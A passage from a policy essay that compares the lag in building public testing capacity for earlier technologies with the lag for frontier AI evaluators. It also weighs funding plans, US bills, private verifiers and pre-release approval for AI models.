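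That result depends on what counts as adoption. A wired home used electricity every evening, but many people who have tried a chatbot rarely use one. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of users use generative AI daily, or about 15 per cent of adults in 2026. Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of all adults used chatbots daily in February 2026. If habits were similar in late 2024, when the institute published its test, between 12 and 20 per cent of adults were daily users. That is still above electricity's 9 per cent, but not five times as high.

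Factories adopted electricity earlier than homes did. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10 per cent in 1900 to 80 per cent in 1930. At a steady rate of growth, the share would have been about 30 per cent in 1908, though growth was probably slower at first. The closest figure for AI is that 28 per cent of employed Americans were using generative AI at work in August 2024 (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Comparing a share of horsepower with a share of workers is inexact, but on this measure the two laboratories opened at about the same stage of adoption.

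The AI estimates are also less exact than they look. The survey described in the Harvard Gazette found nearly 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI in August 2024, while the same researchers' current series gives 44.6 per cent for that quarter.

AI's lag in getting a testing facility looks ordinary once adoption is taken into account. It was probably somewhat longer than electricity's and clearly shorter than the internet's or the telephone's. AI's lag looks worse for the power to refuse a product. New York could reject electric meters when about a tenth of homes had electricity, but neither Britain nor the United States has given its AI testers a similar power. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide, and most of them live in countries with no part in the testing.

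Adoption is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the number of customers, such as wrong bills and slow broadband. It matters less for a danger such as help with a biological weapon, because a single user could be enough to cause the harm.

### What made governments act

Disasters produced laws quickly. In July 1852 the steamboat Henry Clay was wrecked on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new safety law 33 days later. The tainted antitoxin, the sulfanilamide elixir and thalidomide each led to a drug law within about a year of the news.

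But a hastily written law may not make officials more competent. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* infers that the Henry Clay had a valid licence, because carrying passengers without one was manslaughter and a court acquitted its surviving officers of that charge. So an inspector appointed under the 1838 law had probably decided that two lifeboats were enough for 500 people.

Other disasters prompted little action. Deaths from overhead wires led to the shutdown of much of New York's electric lighting in 1889, but the state didn't create its commission for another 18 years, and then mainly because of prices and monopoly. Diet pills containing dinitrophenol killed people for years before Congress let the FDA block dangerous drugs. Governments have also acted without a disaster. Aircraft manufacturers asked for the 1926 law, Congress founded the Bureau of Standards to help science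 and industry, and Britain set up its AI taskforce before any AI catastrophe. The disasters seem to have had more effect on when legislators acted than on how well their agencies could measure anything afterwards.

### Where the first experts came from

An existing public laboratory helped most when its staff already made the kind of measurement the new job required. The Hygienic Laboratory's scientists could test antitoxin before Congress put them in charge of it, and the Bureau of Standards had run aircraft engines during the First World War, ten years before it tested civil ones. The Bureau helped the Federal Power Commission much less, and the Commission went a decade without its own staff. The American AI institute also saved little time by being part of NIST, since Britain's taskforce took about as long despite starting almost from nothing.

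Governments that bought or operated a technology trained people to understand it. The first federal aircraft inspector had flown for the Army, and the Bureau of Standards learned how unreliable light bulbs were because government offices bought so many. The internet is the best evidence that this wasn't enough to make regulators competent. The American government paid for the network's backbone until 1995, yet the FTC had no chief technologist until 2010. The people who had run the network worked for universities and other agencies, and nobody moved them to the regulators. Britain's Post Office also had excellent telephone engineers, but they worked for the network rather than a regulator.

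Borrowing staff is the quickest way to start. The Federal Radio Commission had a usable plan for the airwaves within about two years because the Bureau of Standards and the Navy lent it engineers. But borrowed staff can leave, or their employers can recall them. The Bureau of Chemistry lost its office on fraudulent drug labels when the Public Health Service recalled one doctor, and most of the FTC's visiting professors left after about two years. CAISSI faced the same problem in October 2026, when the White House planned to take three of its senior officials.

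### Fees and the power to demand data

User fees can't explain how any of these agencies began. The FDA had judged drug safety for 54 years before companies started paying for its reviewers, and the New York commission, the Aeronautics Branch and UK AISI all reached their first milestones without charging the firms they tested. The case for fees is that they can expand an agency that is already competent, as they did at the FDA.

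The power to demand data mattered most where the company controlled the evidence, as Merrell did with its thalidomide trials. It mattered less in radio and in the Comcast case, where officials or volunteers could take measurements without the company's help.

Officials who have this power may not use it well. The Interstate Commerce Commission could order telephone companies to keep detailed accounts, but it never learned from those accounts whether a customer's device would damage the network. The FAA could have asked for everything about MCAS but didn't know that it needed to. Companies may also cooperate without a law, as British drug manufacturers did from 1964 and the largest AI companies have mostly done since 2023, but they usually had a strong reason, such as a recent scandal or the threat of stricter rules.

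All six explanations concern what a government can do. The telephone case suggests that willingness matters too, because the FCC got along well with AT&T for years and saw little need to check its claims. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review of several books on technology and power, describes a similar mismatch in AI between those with the leverage to govern it and those with an interest in doing so. An agency with good laboratories and full legal powers could still rely on the industry if its leaders preferred to.

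### Starting an agency and keeping it competent

Agencies often got started with temporary support, such as public anger, borrowed engineers or emergency money. Those that kept their technical capacity usually had a permanent payroll and regular work that required measurement. New York's laboratory certified the lighting companies' standards every month. Radio stations drifted off their frequencies every day, and other broadcasters complained when nobody stopped them. Drug companies kept sending the FDA applications that its staff had to read.

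Regulators' technical capacity tended to shrink where outsiders could take over the work. The government stopped running its own tests of civil aircraft engines once manufacturers had good test stands, and the FAA later passed most of its design findings to manufacturers' employees. The FCC lost most of its engineers despite having had a permanent law since 1934.

On this evidence, the European AI Office is the most likely to survive, though it has the weakest testing record so far. UK AISI has steady work and far more technical staff, but it depends on the support of each new government. CAISI has no founding law or secure budget.

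### What so few cases can show

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of six causes, even with perfect dates. If each cause is either present or absent, the six can combine in 64 ways, while the table has only ten rows, several of which overlap.

The causes are also hard to separate because they occurred together, as with the FDA's fees and deadlines in 1992 and the British taskforce's money and political backing in 2023. The cases are not independent either. The Bureau of Standards helped the electricity commissions, tested the aircraft engines, lent engineers to the radio commission and, under another name, now houses the American AI institute. Part of the apparent general pattern may therefore be due to one unusually useful laboratory.

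The sample also leans towards successful agencies. Even Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who searched systematically, looked for "extreme" cases, agencies that scored highly on measures such as expertise and enforcement. That is a reasonable way to find models worth copying, but it can't show whether weak agencies had the same advantages and failed anyway. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* concludes that regulation succeeds only when it includes technical expertise, central oversight and ways to adapt. Its cases fit that conclusion but are too few to show that all three are necessary.

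Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of milestones and agencies. If Wisconsin replaced New York in the table, electricity's lag from law to laboratory would rise from under one year to more than nine, because Wisconsin's commission still had no laboratory of its own in 1916. If the last milestone were the first product an agency refused, the FDA's figure would no longer be zero. Large differences, such as the one between telephones and aviation, would remain after most such changes, but a difference of a year or two between the AI bodies and New York would not.

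### Is AI too different?

Some writers think the comparison is a mistake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulating frontier AI raises questions that have no good answers yet, about a technology that is hard even to define. Nobody has a standard for a safe model as clear as the one a commission had for a correct meter reading. The paper adds that experts are hard to hire, that public agencies are slow to adopt new tools, and that private bodies seem more promising. *Law Proofing the Future* goes further and doubts that agencies can ever gather the scattered, changing information they would need, least of all for AI.

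California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a technical rule about AI can go out of date. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost over $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. If so, the law would have stopped covering new models of the same size because they would cost less than $100 million to train.

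That argues strongly against fixing a definition early, but only weakly against hiring people who would notice when the definition stops working. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly considers building regulatory capacity necessary, but calls early, heavy-handed rules ineffective when they rest on technical assumptions that may change. It also warns that a government able to monitor AI closely could use that ability to violate people's rights, a risk that hardly arose with electricity meters.

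Defenders of the comparison acknowledge that AI differs from drugs and airplanes. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, accepts that AI has no perfect analogue but still finds it useful to look at how other sectors handle safety. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that because the science of evaluating AI is immature, policymakers who ignored history would have to decide with even less evidence. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance by Matthijs Maas, contrasts AI with space travel and the early internet, and notes that AI mostly changes activities that existing authorities already cover.

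The critics are right that the history of meters, drugs and engines can't show whether an evaluation will reveal what a model is able to do, and that it has no good parallel for a product that its maker can put to dangerous use before selling it. The comparison is sounder for agencies than for tests, since an AI testing body still has to recruit from the industry it judges, persuade a legislature to fund it and keep its best people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also relies on how agencies handled earlier technologies when it predicts that public agencies will be too slow. UK AISI's hundred or more technical staff are some evidence that the prediction can be wrong.

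## Ways to shorten the lag for frontier AI

Most of the detailed proposals for faster public testing are American. The leading AI companies are in the United States, but the government's testing centre, CAISSI, is small. The bills in Congress and the cost estimates still use its old name, CAISI.

### Paying for a larger public evaluator

IFP has priced two versions of CAISI. The $26 million version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. The $84 million version would carry out all the centre's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

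| Part of the larger plan | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Building tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and tracking progress at home and abroad | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing (the remainder) | About $32 million |
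| Total | Up to $84 million |

By the same formula, CAISI's present $15 million pays for about 33 people, $26 million would pay for about 57, and $84 million would pay for about 185. The smaller plan would spend roughly $1.8 million on computing, and the larger would spend roughly $5.7 million.

IFP talked to evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with UK AISI's. It used one salary for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It also assumed that a finished test can run for many years before it needs major changes, so the engineers who built it could move to other work. This assumption looks optimistic, given how quickly new models beat UK AISI's tests. If that pace is typical, CAISI could never move its test builders to other work, and $84 million would probably be too little.

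The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's smaller plan, but it prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out. The Commerce Department could also move money itself. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70 per cent is flexible. The larger plan would take about 11 per cent of that flexible money away from other NIST laboratories.

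The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger organisation, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The plan includes a secure computing centre, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Since anyone who stole the weights would have the model, the computing centre would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments.

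A government facility for testing frontier AI could be small. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing, while Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models. Arranging security takes longer than getting the chips, and under the memo's schedule construction would start only after a year or more. The Bureau of Standards waited more than three years for its main laboratory, so a government that expects to need a secure facility should order it early.

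A bigger budget doesn't help an agency hire people who don't want the job. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty". UK AISI's growth suggests that this can work, though the Federal Trade Commission kept losing the technologists it hired this way.

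A bigger budget also wouldn't make anyone act on the results, which seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to shut down Fable 5.

### Giving the centre a law of its own

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law. The House science committee unanimously advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, enough for about 44 people under IFP's formula, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

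According to Transformer, the figure is low because a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it. FedScoop reports a different reason for the withdrawal, that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Obernolte still thought the real figure would be close to $100 million.

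He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had put that amount in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, fees from developers, and power to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. But according to Roll Call, the draft would also end CAISI's authorities three years after enactment. That might make researchers hesitant to leave a company to work there.

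By July the two had not introduced the whole draft, but they had turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as the last action. Any bill that both chambers haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

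A statute can also assign a job without providing the means to do it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The Aeronautics Branch took 225 days to bring in its first, fairly simple rules in 1926. A forum post from shortly after the bill's introduction, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the new office appears only in a definition, with no appropriation and no special hiring powers. The bill never mentions CAISI, which by then had lost Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. The Federal Radio Commission started in much the same position in 1927 and managed with borrowed engineers.

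The sponsors could fix the funding with an amendment. They should also reconsider the definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. The under secretary could raise that number but not lower it. If companies learn to build dangerous models with less computing, officials could understand the problem and still have no power to include those models.

### Outside assessors, and who pays them

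An agency that can't hire enough experts can use another organisation's. One option is to use federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which are private organisations that work mainly for the government. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Defense Department designate some of these centres to assess AI models under Executive Order 14409. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

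This would add time and cost, but the centres already have federal contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The outside panel on AT&T's claims took a year, but the executive order allows 30 days, so the assessors would have to be ready before a model arrived. The Defense Department also buys AI, so its choice of assessors would not be completely neutral.

A second plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system but would not pick their auditors, which would remove much of the auditors' reason to be lenient. Because participation would be voluntary, the company most in need of an audit could stay out.

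The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers. It would apply this requirement to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The process has several steps:

1. A verifier applies to the Commerce Department for a licence, and has to show that its methods are adequate and that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer picks a licensed verifier and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
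3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the department at the same time. Its report covers models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the plan is good enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

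A separate auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its own safety plan. The company could pay this auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. The bill leaves the rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest to the department.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 is looser. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that the company they evaluate could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves.

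| Scheme | Who vets assessors | Who chooses one | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research centres | Defense Department | The government | The government |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Commerce Department | The developer | Probably the developer |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody | Probably the developer | The developer may pay |

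Only the research centres would clearly produce independent measurements. The clearinghouse comes close.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that these verifiers can adapt faster than a government. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods, and wants the government to revoke the licences of those that do poor work. FAI, a technology policy think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing detailed technical standards in law. This is an advantage because AI tests go out of date quickly.

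The danger is that auditors will compete to be undemanding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that auditors under Anthropic's draft would offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Licensing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if it gave no warning about models it had passed that turned out to be unsafe. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits.

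The FAA had similar trouble supervising Boeing's certification unit. The FRONTIER Act's best safeguard is that the department could order another assessment at any time to try to reproduce a finding. That would work only if the department employed someone who could recognise a doubtful report, so a government that uses outside assessors needs fewer experts of its own but still needs some.

### Approval before release

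None of these bills would make a company get permission before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register and pay a fee to cover the cost of registration. In an emergency, it would also let the secretary of commerce stop a model, including one a company uses only internally. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

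Under the bill, the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published relevant methods. An official who wanted to avoid this requirement would have a reason not to publish any, so the bill should require the department to publish them.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The judge would give no special weight to the department's view. A judge has even less technical competence than the department, though the company's wish for a court is understandable after the summer's shutdown. Hashim also notes that the draft would have the court weigh the harm of blocking a model but doesn't mention the harm of releasing it. *Anthropic Does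 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than a Senate compromise would give it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In October the top Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, the post Cantwell holds, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

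Under full approval, a developer would submit its evidence and give the agency access to the finished model, and the agency would have a fixed time to accept or refuse it. Fees could easily pay for this. If six companies split the $84 million cost of IFP's larger plan equally, each would pay $14 million a year. For a company that had spent the FRONTIER Act's minimum of $10 billion over three years, that would be about 0.4 per cent of its yearly AI spending. But with so few payers, each would supply a sixth of the agency's budget and could have more influence over the agency than any one drug company has over the FDA.

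The older agencies give conflicting evidence on whether officials should have the power to block products before they are good at testing them. The FDA learned by using its power to refuse unsafe drugs, which brought in data that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. But it had too few reviewers for all the applications, and the FCC misread its evidence and banned the Hush-A-Phone, a harmless telephone attachment.

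New York's electricity commission opened a laboratory a year before it adopted its specifications for meters. A similar sequence would suit AI. Congress or Parliament could immediately require companies to submit models for testing, which would give testers practice and a steady supply of data. Legislators could then let officials refuse a model that failed one published test they already knew how to run, such as whether well-known jailbreaks defeat its safeguards. Officials could add other tests as they mastered them.

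The drug lag is the best argument against going further quickly. A useful model might wait months for an overworked reviewer, while software companies expect to release several versions a year. Short deadlines and narrow tests would limit the delay but let some dangers through. Requiring approval for sale would also not catch a company that uses a model carelessly internally.

### Borrowing from other agencies

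AI testing requires some expertise that exists mainly inside governments. A company can't easily hire someone who knows how to design a nuclear weapon, and it shouldn't keep the answers to a test on that subject. IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. Other agencies can lend staff without charge, and universities can send people on temporary assignments.

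Facilities are harder to share free of charge. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that CAISI use the Energy Department's classified computers until it has its own, an arrangement that could start within six months. Running the department's computing facility at Oak Ridge costs about $200 million to $300 million a year, so a few hundred chips there would add little to that cost. But the draft Great American AI Act would require users to reimburse the national laboratories unless the secretary of commerce waived the charge.

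Borrowed staff gave the Federal Radio Commission a quick start, but a lender can recall its staff, as the Bureau of Chemistry found. IFP doubts that loans and similar stopgaps would be enough even for its $26 million version of CAISI. Fixed-term loan agreements would make recalls less disruptive, and CAISI could borrow staff for rare specialties while hiring its own people for everyday testing.

Some members of Congress have considered moving the whole centre to the Energy, War or State Department, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has the computers and the classified information, and the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with testing companies' products. A move would solve that conflict, but more of the results might be classified, which would prevent outside researchers from checking them.

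### Doing less than the companies do

A government could decide not to compete with AI companies, which pay more, know their own models better and already run many of the tests that matter. In both versions of CAISI, IFP assigns few staff to general tests of ability because companies do these well. In 1916, the Bureau of Standards gave state commissions similar advice about the big utilities' laboratories.

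Checking a company's methods takes a few experienced people and very little computing. They would read the test plan before the company ran the tests and ask how many attempts the model would get, which tools it could use and what results the company would count as dangerous. The FDA reviews plans for drug trials in much the same way.

Repeating a sample of the tests takes more work, but even a small sample can catch a careless company. Suppose a safety report contains 40 results and four are wrong. An agency that repeats five at random has a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. If it repeats ten, the chance is 70 per cent. If it repeats five at each of three releases, each with the same number of results and errors, the chance of picking at least one wrong result across the three is 81 per cent. The company wouldn't know which results the agency would check, so it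 would have to take care with all of them. These figures assume that a repeat test would reveal the error, which may not be true if the agency copies a flawed method.

Requiring companies to hand over data takes the fewest specialists, since lawyers can write the order and the company does most of the work, though someone who understands the models still has to read what it sends. A regulator could ask for complete transcripts of dangerous tests, records of failed safeguards and reports of incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had happened, and to summarize the catastrophic risks from models in internal use, normally every three months.

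A small staff therefore has to be skilled enough to notice what a company has left out, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS. To keep that skill, its members should design and run at least a few difficult tests of their own each year, even when a company could run them better.
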